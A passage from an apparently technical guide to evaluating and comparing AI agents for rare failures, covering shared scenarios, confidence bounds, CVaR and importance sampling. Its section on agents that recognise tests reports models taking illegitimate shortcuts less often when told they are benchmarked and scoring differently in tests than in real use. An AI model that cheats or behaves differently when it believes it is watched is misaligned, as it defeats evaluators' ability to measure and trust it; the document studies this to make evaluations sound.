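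The comparison has other weaknesses. The benchmark gives half credit for some answers while the deep test counts failures, so part of the disagreement may come from the scoring. The shallow test had already identified the worst model, which failed 32% of the time against 7–11% for the others. Broadwater also used the fewest runs at the highest temperature, where the preprint reports that estimates settle more slowly.

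### The same scenarios for every candidate

If candidates face different scenarios, one of them may win because it drew an easier set. Giving all of them the same scenarios removes this source of luck. Suppose candidates X and Y have returns with standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y, and the correlation between their returns on the same scenario is ρ. Over n scenarios:

- variance of the average difference = (σ_X² + σ_Y² − 2ρσ_Xσ_Y) / n

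With separate scenarios, the last term disappears. If both standard deviations are 10 and ρ is 0.8, the variance is 200/n for separate scenarios and 40/n for shared ones, so shared scenarios give the same precision with a fifth as many.

Pairing helps less reliably with rare failures, because the gain depends on whether the candidates fail on the same scenarios. Suppose A fails ten times as often as B, and B fails only on scenarios where A also fails. Pairing then cuts the variance of the difference in their failure rates by only about 18%, because B passes most of the scenarios that A fails. If two candidates each fail 0.5% of the time and share four-fifths of their failures, pairing cuts the variance by 80%.

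Simulations allow a closer match. A random seed is the number that starts a simulator's random number generator, and two runs with the same seed draw the same numbers in the same order. An evaluator comparing two rules for reordering stock can use the same seed to test both with the same customers on the same days. If one rule triggers an extra random draw, such as for a delivery delay, every later draw shifts by one place and the customers no longer match. Using separate generators for demand and delays prevents this.

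Seeds help less with language models. Two models that share a seed still produce unrelated text, and a simulated customer replies to whatever the agent has just written. But the evaluator can fix the task, the database contents and the customer's goal.

### Picking a small test from a large pool

Running every candidate on every scenario can be impractical, especially if people have to take part. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, an algorithm that picks a few scenarios to stand in for a large pool. It first runs some existing agents, called tuning policies, once each on the whole pool. It then looks for a small set of weighted scenarios whose combined score is close to the score on the full pool.

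Two things are uncertain when someone builds such a test. Future candidates may differ from the tuning policies, and the designers may change their minds about which scenarios matter most. RPOSST handles both with a game between two players, which repeats over many rounds:

1. The first player chooses a small set of scenarios and their weights.
2. The algorithm draws N pairs at random, each made of one tuning policy and one way of weighting the full pool.
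3. The second player keeps the k pairs on which the small test's score is furthest from the full score.
4. The first player's loss is the average error over those k pairs, and it adjusts its weights to do better next time.

This is k-of-N robustness. The first player minimises the average error when k equals N, and prepares for the worst pair in every hundred when k = 1 and N = 100. As N grows with k/N held fixed, the loss approaches the CVaR, a tail measure, of the test's own error.

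Morrill and colleagues tried RPOSST on an invented passing game, two sets of poker programs, and the racing game Gran Turismo 7. In each domain they had every policy play every other, so each served as both a candidate and an opponent. They held out 20% to 60% of the policies, built tests of one to three opponents from the rest, and measured the error on the held-out policies. RPOSST roughly matched or beat the simpler methods in every domain. Its advantage was clearest on the hardest-to-score policies in Gran Turismo and one of the poker sets.

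In Gran Turismo, the method reduced 46 opponents to two and chose the same two in 90% of trials. One won about half its races, so it divided the candidates evenly. The other was weaker and helped identify both the worst candidates and the best, which nearly always beat it. Races against these two identified the same three strongest policies as races against all 46.

But the guarantee covers the error in a weighted average score. A scenario on which only one candidate in 50 crashes does little to predict average scores, so the algorithm is unlikely to keep it. When Morrill and colleagues changed the scoring to penalise collisions, every method's errors rose and RPOSST lost its advantage. A two-scenario test can help discard weak candidates early, but it is a poor way to compare tail risk among the rest.

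### Whether candidates fail on the same scenarios

Pairing helps most when candidates share their hard cases, and a small fixed test relies on something similar. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, a preprint, checked this for self-driving software. They took 151 difficult traffic scenes from a Waymo dataset and compared two planners, Poutine and RAP, which each propose a path for the next few seconds. They defined hard cases in three ways:

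- People judged whether the planner's path added a danger that the path of an expert driver did not. The two planners' failures overlapped by 73%.
- The researchers measured the average distance between the planner's path and the expert's over five seconds. The worst 10% of scenes overlapped by 56.2%.
- They used the dataset's own scores, which come from human ratings of paths. Here the worst 10% overlapped by only 25%.

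Sun and colleagues conclude that the judgement of added danger finds scenes that are hard for different planners, while the other two judgements depend more on the planner. Their counts make this doubtful. By the added-danger judgement, RAP failed on 63 scenes and Poutine on 80, with 46 in common. Those 46 are 73% of RAP's failures but only 57.5% of Poutine's. Poutine also added a danger in at least 53% of the scenes, and in 65% by the preprint's headline figure, so about the same share of randomly chosen scenes would be among its failures.

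The worst 10%, by contrast, is 16 scenes per planner, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 11%. Against that baseline, 56.2% is a strong overlap and 73% a modest one. But the samples are tiny, as the overlaps of 56.2% and 25% are nine and four scenes out of 16.

In a separate simulation benchmark, Sun and colleagues compared five planners and found overlaps of only 17% to 44% between the scenes on which each scored zero. Which cases are hard seems to depend considerably on the candidate. This is a problem for the common practice of building tests from scenarios that the current agent got wrong. The current agent fails all of them by construction, and a replacement may look safer simply because it fails on different scenarios. Such tests are useful for checking that old failures are gone, but scenarios for comparing candidates should come from a source that doesn't depend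 on any of them.

### When deployment differs from the test

Even a carefully separated set of scenarios represents deployment only if the two are similar. The simplest mismatch is in how often each kind of scenario appears. Suppose an agent fails on 0.4% of ordinary requests and on 10% of requests to delete records. If deletions make up 1% of the test but 5% of real requests, the overall failure probability is about 0.5% in the test and 0.88% in deployment. An evaluator who has recorded the failure rate for each kind of request can reweight the results when the mix changes, provided the test included enough deletions to estimate their failure rate.

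Reweighting can't correct for a kind of scenario that the test left out. If such scenarios make up 1% of deployment and the agent fails on all of them, an agent with a measured failure probability of 0.5% will fail about 1.5% of the time in deployment. More testing on the existing scenarios would not reveal this. Incident reports and logs of real use can help find the missing scenarios.

The simulator can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues warn that in many driving simulations, the other drivers effectively always yield. A planner that speeds up when it should give way may never crash in such a simulation but would be dangerous on a real road.

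### Agents that recognise a test

Language models add another kind of mismatch, because they can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from September, measured how well 12 models could do this on 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

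These figures depend on the questions asked and on which model wrote the transcripts. Questions that work well for one model can lower another's score by up to 0.08, and every judge found real transcripts more realistic when Claude models had written them. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice unprompted.

However, models do notice unprompted that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to say it was being tested. It also found that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested but did not always put it into words, so a search of the model's written reasoning would miss some of it.

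When choosing among agents, it matters whether recognising a test changes what an agent does, and in which direction. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link spontaneous awareness of being evaluated to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (November 2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

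OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company compared how well six models heeded warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of its coding tool, Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Statements that the model was being tested appeared in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 24% of real ones.

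The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have affected their results. Models that correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The second group may have done worse because they took the warnings for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

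Other results suggest a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. Because the size and direction of awareness's effect vary across models and tests, evaluators can't apply a standard correction for it.

Pairing doesn't remove the problem either, since candidates may differ in how often they recognise the same scenarios as tests. Suppose an agent fails 2% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises three-quarters of the test scenarios. Its measured failure probability is 0.5%, the same as A's, although it fails four times as often as A in real use.

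Evaluators can make scenarios more realistic, but models can still recognize simulations, even those based on real conversations. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that models notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses. OpenAI also uses AI agents to look for failures in its models. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that the results depend on the agents' access and resources and don't measure how often the failures occur in real use.

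It therefore helps to record how often each candidate appears to recognise the test, and to compare its behaviour with logs from limited real use where that is safe. Even then, the evidence is sometimes too weak to support a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

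## How many test runs rare failures require

Suppose the test scenarios represent deployment well and a candidate agent behaves the same way in both. If the agent never fails in testing, its failure probability could still be above zero, but the evaluator can rule out values high enough that at least one failure would have been likely.

An agent with failure probability p completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To rule out failure probabilities of 0.5% or more with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs enough runs that 0.995^n is at most 0.05:

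- n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.995) = 597.6, so 598 clean runs

For a limit of 0.05%, the same calculation gives 5,990 clean runs. In general, n clean runs put an upper limit of 1 − δ^(1/n) on the failure probability, where δ is the risk of error the evaluator accepts. With δ = 0.05, this limit is close to 3/n, known as the rule of three. After 200 clean runs the limit is about 1.5%, three times policy A's failure probability. After 50 it is 5.8%, and after 10 it is 26%.

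Raising the confidence level adds far fewer runs than lowering the failure-rate limit. Going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the 598 runs to 919, while a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. The humanoid that Uesato and colleagues studied fell about once in 110,000 runs. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence would take about 330,000 runs without a failure, more than the 300,000 runs used to train it.

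The candidate's failure probability also has to be well below the limit, or it will probably fail during the test. Policy B's is 0.05%, a tenth of the limit, yet it has only a 74% chance of completing 598 clean runs. For a 90% chance, an agent would need a failure probability of about 0.018%.

### What 95% confidence means

The confidence level is 1 − δ. At 95%, an evaluator who repeated the whole test many times would state a correct limit in at least 95% of the repeats. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that people often misread this as a 95% probability that one particular result is correct.

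Suppose a company tests 100 agents that all fail slightly more than 0.5% of the time. About five of them will complete 598 runs without a failure and be wrongly certified as failing less than 0.5% of the time. An evaluator who tests several agents therefore has to correct for the number tested.

A Bayesian calculation can give the probability that a particular agent's failure probability is below a given limit, but it needs a starting assumption. If the evaluator initially considers every failure probability from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 597 runs without a failure, there is a 95% probability that the true value is below 0.5%. Few people would consider a failure probability of 90% as likely as one of 0.1% for an agent that is ready to deploy.

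Both calculations assume independent runs, so if cases from the same customer tend to fail together, the effective n is closer to the number of customers than to the number of runs. For tests with several runs per task, the preprint *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a lower confidence limit on the agent's performance for each task and counts how many of these limits fall below a chosen threshold. A binomial calculation then bounds the chance of poor performance on a new task. More runs per task tighten the limits, while more tasks reduce the uncertainty about tasks that weren't in the test.

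### When the candidate fails during the test

A failure doesn't make certification impossible, but it raises the number of runs. With k failures in n runs, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ:

- P(at most k failures in n runs, if the failure probability is p) = δ

With k = 0, this reduces to the clean-run formula. The table shows roughly how many runs it takes to certify a candidate at 95% confidence.

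| Failures in the test | Runs to certify below 0.5% | Runs to certify below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 5,990 |
| 1 | 947 | 9,490 |
| 2 | 1,260 | 12,590 |
| 5 | 2,100 | 21,020 |
| 10 | 3,390 | 33,920 |

Allowing one failure makes a good candidate more likely to pass. If the evaluator plans 947 runs and accepts one failure, B passes 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the 598-run test. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time still passes only 5% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding 349 runs to the shorter test after a failure at run 500 raises the risk of error.

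Many people instead report error bars based on the normal distribution, usually the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. These error bars have zero width when an agent never fails. In a simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, nominally 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time. That simulation covered success rates from 0 to 100%, and the intervals are far less reliable when failures are rare. Agent A has a 37% chance of no failures in 200 runs, so its interval misses the true failure rate at least 37% of the time.

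In a safety certificate, the extra width of the Clopper–Pearson interval is worth accepting because the interval never falls short of its stated confidence if the runs are independent. The Wilson interval is approximate and can fall short when failures are rare. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too wide and prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which is reasonable advice for a typical benchmark score.

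### CORE-RL

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), an October preprint, uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to certify agents that vendors supply as sealed software. The evaluator sends observations and receives actions but can't inspect the agent's internals or training.

A run counts as a failure if the agent doesn't complete its task or if its accumulated safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. Counting both keeps an agent from passing just by stopping before it does anything dangerous. An agent passes only if the 90% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is at most 5%.

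The researchers trained four policies in each of three simulated environments, using two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and their Lagrangian versions, which also penalise safety costs during training. In one environment, a four-legged robot has to walk; in the other two, a car and a simpler "point" robot have to reach goals. The researchers ran each policy 10,000 times in every test setting, including settings with noise added to its observations or actions. They tightened the bounds so that the 90% confidence applied to each group of settings as a whole.

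Only two of the 12 policies passed without noise. Of the ten that failed, seven would have passed on task performance alone and three on safety alone, with one policy in both groups. These are some of the results:

| Policy | Environment | Failed the task | Exceeded the safety budget | Either | Upper bound on either | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Ant | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Fail |
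| PPO | Car | 0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Fail |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Point | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Fail |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Car | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Point | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Ant | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |

The car policy trained with TRPO-Lagrangian would have passed separate tests of task performance and safety. It failed the combined test because the two kinds of failure mostly happened in different runs, and counting both raised the upper bound to just above 5%.

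That verdict could easily have been different. The policy failed in 460 of 10,000 runs without noise. When the researchers added a little noise to its actions, it failed in 444 and passed. The noise probably did not make the car safer, since a difference of 16 failures is well within chance. Without the correction for testing several settings, 460 failures would have given an upper bound of about 4.9% on the failure probability, which is low enough to pass. When a policy narrowly fails certification, there was too little evidence to certify it, and its true failure probability may well be below 5%.

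The safety budget matters more. The Lagrangian policies had trained with a cost limit of 25, but the main test used a budget of 100. When GS and colleagues applied a budget of 25 to the TRPO-Lagrangian ant, its average upper bound under one kind of bounded noise rose from 3% to 80%. Even the 5% threshold is lenient for rare catastrophes, since it is ten times A's failure probability.

#### Stopping when the result looks good

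GS and colleagues also calculate the minimum number of runs needed to meet their 5% threshold. At 90% confidence, it takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. They suggest adding runs only while certification still looks feasible, instead of always doing 10,000.

This saves runs, but the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't account for repeated checks. If an evaluator checks after 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs and stops at the first pass, a policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has about a 10% chance of passing at the first check. Its chance of passing at any of the four checks is about 20%, twice the stated risk. The main CORE-RL results don't have this problem because they use a fixed 10,000 runs.

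*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* gives the same warning about comparing robot policies. An evaluator who finds no clear winner, adds trials and repeats an ordinary test raises the risk of a false result. The paper offers a sequential test, which spreads the permitted risk over all the checks and can end without a winner.

### Comparing two candidates

When comparing the agents, the evaluator may conclude that B is safer when it isn't (a type I error) or fail to detect that B is safer when it is (a type II error). Suppose the evaluator will accept a 5% risk of the first error and a 20% risk of the second.

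If A and B were equally safe and had the same number of runs, each failure would be equally likely to come from either. The chance that five failures all came from A would be 1/32, or 3%, so a 5–0 split is enough to declare B safer. Splits of 7–1 and 9–2 are also enough, but 4–0 is not. With A's and B's actual failure probabilities, about 1,900 runs of each give an 81% chance of a split wide enough to declare B safer. In a typical test of that size, A fails nine or ten times and B about once. With 200 runs each, the chance is below 1%.

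That makes 3,800 runs in total. Certifying that B's failure probability is below 0.5% took 947 runs, with a better chance of success, because the limit was known. In a comparison, the evaluator must also estimate A's failure probability from the test.

The number of runs a comparison needs also depends on the gap between the candidates. If one fails 0.5% of the time and the other 0.45%, detecting the difference would take about 234,000 runs of each, though it would hardly matter which one the operator chose. An agent that fails 5% of the time is easily better than one that fails 20% of the time, but it can still be unacceptable.

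Running both candidates on the same scenarios somewhat reduces the number of scenarios needed. The standard analysis, McNemar's test, uses only the scenarios where one candidate fails and the other doesn't. If B fails only where A also fails, about 1,500 shared scenarios are as informative as 1,900 separate ones.

These numbers are far higher than is normal in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends about 100 real runs to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points. It calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference between two policies, but A and B differ by only 0.45 points.

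### Estimating CVaR

To estimate CVaR, the evaluator sorts the returns from lowest to highest, R(1) to R(n), and averages the lowest αn of them:

- estimated CVaR(α) = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(αn)] / (αn)

If αn isn't a whole number, the next run counts for the remaining fraction. With 1,000 runs and α = 1%, the estimate is the average of ten runs, and the other 990 affect only which ten are included.

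For A, each failure among those ten lowers the estimate by 210. A typical test has five failures, which gives the true value of −950. A test with two failures gives −320 and one with eight gives −1,580, and about a quarter of tests miss the true value by at least that much. The estimate's standard error is about 470, which is 1/α = 100 times the standard error of A's average return over the same 1,000 runs (4.7).

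A 1,000-run test can't give the true value for B, which is −19.25. The estimate is 85 if the test has no failures, which happens 61% of the time, and −123.5 if it has one.

#### A guaranteed lower limit

An evaluator who wants a certificate needs a limit that the true CVaR is unlikely to fall below. Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived one for returns that can't fall below a known minimum. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026), a preprint, explains the same bound as the CVaR of a deliberately worsened distribution. For returns, it works like this:

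1. Calculate ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of runs at or below any return is at most ε higher than the observed share.
2. Take a fraction ε of the runs from the top of the sample and give them the worst possible return.
3. Calculate the CVaR of this altered sample. That is the lower limit.

With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, ε is 3.9%, so the altered runs fill the entire worst 1% and the limit is the worst possible return. The test gives no information until ε is below α, which requires more than ln(1/δ) / (2α²) runs, or about 15,000. Even with 100,000 runs, the limit for A would typically be about −1,760, far below the true −950.

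The margin of error therefore shrinks with √n but grows with 1/α. Brown's older bound (2007) grows only with 1/√α, but it requires continuous returns, which A and B don't have. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) describes Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound as very sharp in experiments despite its worse dependence on α.

For candidates like A, counting failures works better. Suppose the evaluator defines a failure as any return below some value c, and calls the worst possible return m. If the Clopper–Pearson bound on the failure probability is u, and u is below α, then:

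- CVaR(α) ≥ c − (c − m) × u/α

With 50 failures in 10,000 runs of A, u is about 0.63%. If c = 100 and m = −2,000, the limit is about −1,230. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound would give −2,000 for the same runs. The shortcut works well here because A's ordinary runs all return the same amount. If their returns varied widely, a low c would weaken the limit, and a high c would count ordinary runs as failures.

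Either way, the evaluator has to know the worst possible return. The published paper stated that the bound on the dangerous side didn't depend on that value, but *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this. A careless choice of range for the returns can make a bound useless even for an average. GS and colleagues' car policy had an average reward of about 23, but the guaranteed lower limit on that average was −277. The margin of 300 implies they allowed returns to vary over a range of 20,000.

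### Heavy tails

Sometimes there is no known worst return. The harm from a deleted database depends on who was using it, and the worst case may be many times more harmful than anything in the test. A distribution has a heavy tail when its extreme outcomes, though rare, are large enough to dominate the average.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a preprint, work out how much this slows CVaR estimation. They describe the tail with a number λ between 0 and 1, where a smaller λ allows heavier tails. Their error bound is proportional to:

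- (1/α) × n^(−λ/(1+λ))

With λ = 1, the error shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With λ = 0.5 it takes eight times as many, and with λ = 0.25, 32 times as many. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate without stronger assumptions. *Estimating and backtesting risk under heavy tails* (2022) notes that CVaR doesn't exist if the tail is so heavy that the average loss is infinite.

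They also construct a case in which changing one observation can reverse the ranking of two candidates by estimated CVaR, however large the test. The chance of this shrinks only slowly as the test grows. Policy C, which fails 0.05% of the time with a return of −15,000, illustrates how a reversal can happen. In 1,000 runs, C's estimated CVaR is 100 if it never fails and −1,410 if it fails once. A's true CVaR is −950, so a single run can move C from well above A to well below it.

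Assumptions about the tail can give tighter limits. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) derives bounds for returns with no fixed minimum, including stronger ones for light tails. But ten runs in the tail are hardly enough to show whether it is light, and extrapolating to failures worse than those observed is difficult for the same reason.

### When the bootstrap fails

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results. It needs no formula for the tail, but it can't account for failures that never occurred in the test. B never fails in 61% of 1,000-run tests, and every resample of those tests gives a CVaR of 85. A nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true value of −19.25 at most 39% of the time.

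Heavy tails cause a different problem. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) cites a 1987 proof by Athreya that the ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong distribution for an average when the variance is infinite. CVaR is an average over the tail, so in such cases the bootstrap can be wrong for it too, even with many runs.

The bootstrap does better under milder conditions. In simulations for *Asymptotics for the expected shortfall* (2016), it worked for CVaR even in irregular cases where it fails for the quantile. *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (2020) proves that it is consistent for extreme quantiles and tail probabilities in heavy-tailed distributions. But consistency only describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy for a test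 with ten runs in the tail. An evaluator who has seen only a handful of failures is better off with a Clopper–Pearson bound.

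## Directing test runs where they tell most

The run counts in the previous section assume that each kind of scenario appears in the test as often as it will in deployment. Most runs in such a test reveal little. If a candidate fails once in 200 runs, the other 199 mostly confirm that it can do ordinary work. An evaluator who has some idea of where failures happen can test there more often and correct for the extra testing afterwards. They can also stop testing candidates that have no realistic chance of being chosen.

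### Importance sampling

Importance sampling, the technique that Kahn and Goertzel applied to radiation shields in 1949, draws test scenarios from a different distribution than the one in deployment. Statisticians call it the proposal distribution. Suppose scenario x appears with probability p(x) in deployment and q(x) in the test. Each run then gets a weight:

- w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Let c_i be 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate from n runs is:

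- estimated failure probability = [w(x_1) × c_1 + … + w(x_n) × c_n] / n

If a kind of scenario is ten times as common in the test as in deployment, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. Over many repeated tests, the estimate averages out to the true failure probability, as long as the test has some chance of drawing every scenario on which the candidate can fail. To estimate CVaR with the same weights, the evaluator sorts the runs from worst to best and takes the weighted average of the worst ones, stopping when their weights add up to αn.

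One version of policy A fails 10% of the time on 5% of scenarios. If those scenarios are requests to delete records, a plain test of 1,000 runs contains about 50 deletions, of which about five fail. If the evaluator instead makes half the test runs deletions, about 50 fail, and each counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is still 50 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.5%, but it is based on 50 failures instead of five. Its standard error drops from 0.22 to 0.07 percentage points, which a plain test would need about 10,000 runs to match.

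#### How a proposal can hide a failure

Now suppose the agent also fails on some ordinary requests, unknown to the evaluator, and these failures raise the true failure probability by 0.2 points to 0.7%. An evaluator who devotes 99% of the test to deletions makes only ten ordinary runs, and there is a 98% chance that none of them fails. The estimate is then about 0.5% with an apparent standard error of 0.05 points, which looks precise but is four standard errors too low. In the remaining 2% of tests, an ordinary run fails and counts as 0.95/0.01 = 95 failures, so the estimate jumps to about 10%. The estimate is right on average, but almost no single test gives a result close to 0.7%.

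| Share of the 1,000 runs on deletions | Chance of seeing an ordinary failure | Standard error if only deletions fail | Standard error if both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (plain test) | 86% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 50% | 65% | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.05 | 1.38 |
| 80% (the 99% proposal, mixed with plain draws) | 34% | 0.05 | 0.31 |

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a preprint on language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make an estimate collapse even when the test produces many failures.

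The last row of the table shows a common safeguard, defensive sampling, which the preprint *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) also uses. The evaluator draws a fifth of the scenarios from the deployment distribution and the rest from the proposal, so no weight can exceed 5. This makes the estimate much more accurate if the proposal was bad, and only slightly less accurate if it was good. But about two-thirds of such tests still miss the ordinary failures.

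An evaluator can also use the 200 runs drawn from the deployment distribution to compute a Clopper–Pearson bound. The bound is calculated from a whole number of failures, so it doesn't apply to weighted failures.

### Learning where an agent fails

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested a car in a racing game and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. A scenario was a track shape for the car and a starting pose for the humanoid. Unlike the evaluator in the deletion example, they did not already know which scenarios were risky, so they wanted a predictor f(x) that would give the chance of failure on scenario x before they ran the agent on it.

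Training such a predictor takes many examples of failure, and the finished humanoid hardly ever fell. But earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often during training, and the records of those falls already existed. The method works as follows:

1. During training, record the scenario of each run, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training procedure added to the agent's actions, and whether the run failed.
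2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure, f(x), for the finished agent.
3. Draw a scenario from the deployment distribution and keep it with probability √f(x). Repeat until one is kept.
4. Run the finished agent on that scenario. If it fails, add 1/√f(x) to a running total.
5. After the last run, divide the total by the number of runs, then multiply by the average of √f over a large sample of scenarios from the deployment distribution.

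The last step needs no extra runs of the agent, only of the network, which takes far less computation. Suppose the average of √f is 0.02. A pose with f = 0.01 has a 10% chance of being kept, and a fall from it counts as 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 of a failure. A pose with f = 0.0001 has a 1% chance of being kept, and a fall from it counts as 0.02/0.01 = 2 failures.

#### Why the square root

Uesato and colleagues prove that sampling in proportion to √f gives the lowest possible variance if f is accurate. Suppose two kinds of scenario are equally common, and the agent fails 1% of the time on one and 0.01% of the time on the other. Sampling in proportion to f itself puts 99% of the runs on the riskier kind. A failure on the safer kind is then very unlikely but counts as about 50 failures, so the variance is the same as in a plain test. Sampling in proportion to √f puts 91% of the runs on the riskier kind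 and cuts the variance by 40%.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* gives f itself as the best choice. That holds when the scenario completely determines the outcome, because f is then always 0 or 1 and equals its own square root. It doesn't hold for agents that sometimes pass and sometimes fail the same scenario.

#### What the method achieved

Uesato and colleagues first used f just to find a failure. For this they drew a large batch of random scenarios (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid), ran the agent on the one with the highest f, and repeated with a new batch until it failed. They did this for five agents in each domain:

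| Median over five agents | Random testing | With the predictor | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a driving failure | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Runs to find a humanoid failure | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Using the predictor cut the computing time needed to find a humanoid failure from 77 hours to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training, took a median of 10,000 runs for the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to handle all of those situations.

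The gains were much smaller for estimating the failure probability, which an evaluator needs to choose an agent. Getting within a factor of three of the true value with 95% probability took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for driving and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, or about 14 and 34 times fewer. Estimation is harder because it has to cover all the bad scenarios, not just find one.

They then returned to the 50 saved versions of the humanoid, most of which random testing could not rank. The predictor-guided test quickly identified the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable as random testing's choice. To check this, the researchers had to run each version 160,000 times, a total of 8 million runs that took 231 days of processor time. Two versions never fell in those runs. They counted each as failing once in 160,000 runs, so the true improvement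 may be larger.

#### When weaker agents mislead

The method assumes that weaker agents fail in ways similar to the finished agent. The predictor f can overestimate how often the agent fails, even by a factor of 100, as long as the factor is the same on every scenario, because it then cancels out in the weights. But if training has removed the old failures and introduced new ones, f may be lowest where the finished agent is dangerous.

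Uesato and colleagues designed their humanoid predictor to give higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data, so the test doesn't neglect them. As a further precaution, they suggest running a plain test alongside the guided one and using the plain test's result if it finds several failures. The combined test then takes at most twice as many runs as a plain test.

They argue that their accurate estimates show good coverage, because a neglected failure would have made the estimates vary widely. They could check the accuracy because they had measured the true failure probabilities separately, with 20 million plain runs for the humanoid. An evaluator without those measurements might see a stable estimate that is too low, as in the deletion example.

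The assumption was also easier to meet in the selection experiment, because the candidates were versions of one agent and the predictor learned from that agent's own training. An evaluator comparing agents from different vendors usually has no training records, and those agents may fail in quite different ways.

Later researchers still concentrated tests on likely failures but built the proposal in other ways. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses the cross-entropy method, which tests a broad range of cases, shifts the proposal toward those that failed, and repeats. Uesato and colleagues had ruled this method out because their finished agent failed too rarely to provide a starting point. The method suits the language models in the preprint better because their failures were concentrated in parts of the range.

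### Rare outputs of language models

A language model can fail on a prompt it has handled safely many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They first measured this by brute force, sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five small open models.

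Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when judged on one answer per request, with each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. Over 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%. Like the worst observed run, these figures depend heavily on the number of repeats. They also depend on the automatic judge. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. The judge's actual rate of false flags is probably lower, because only 18% of requests produced a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B.

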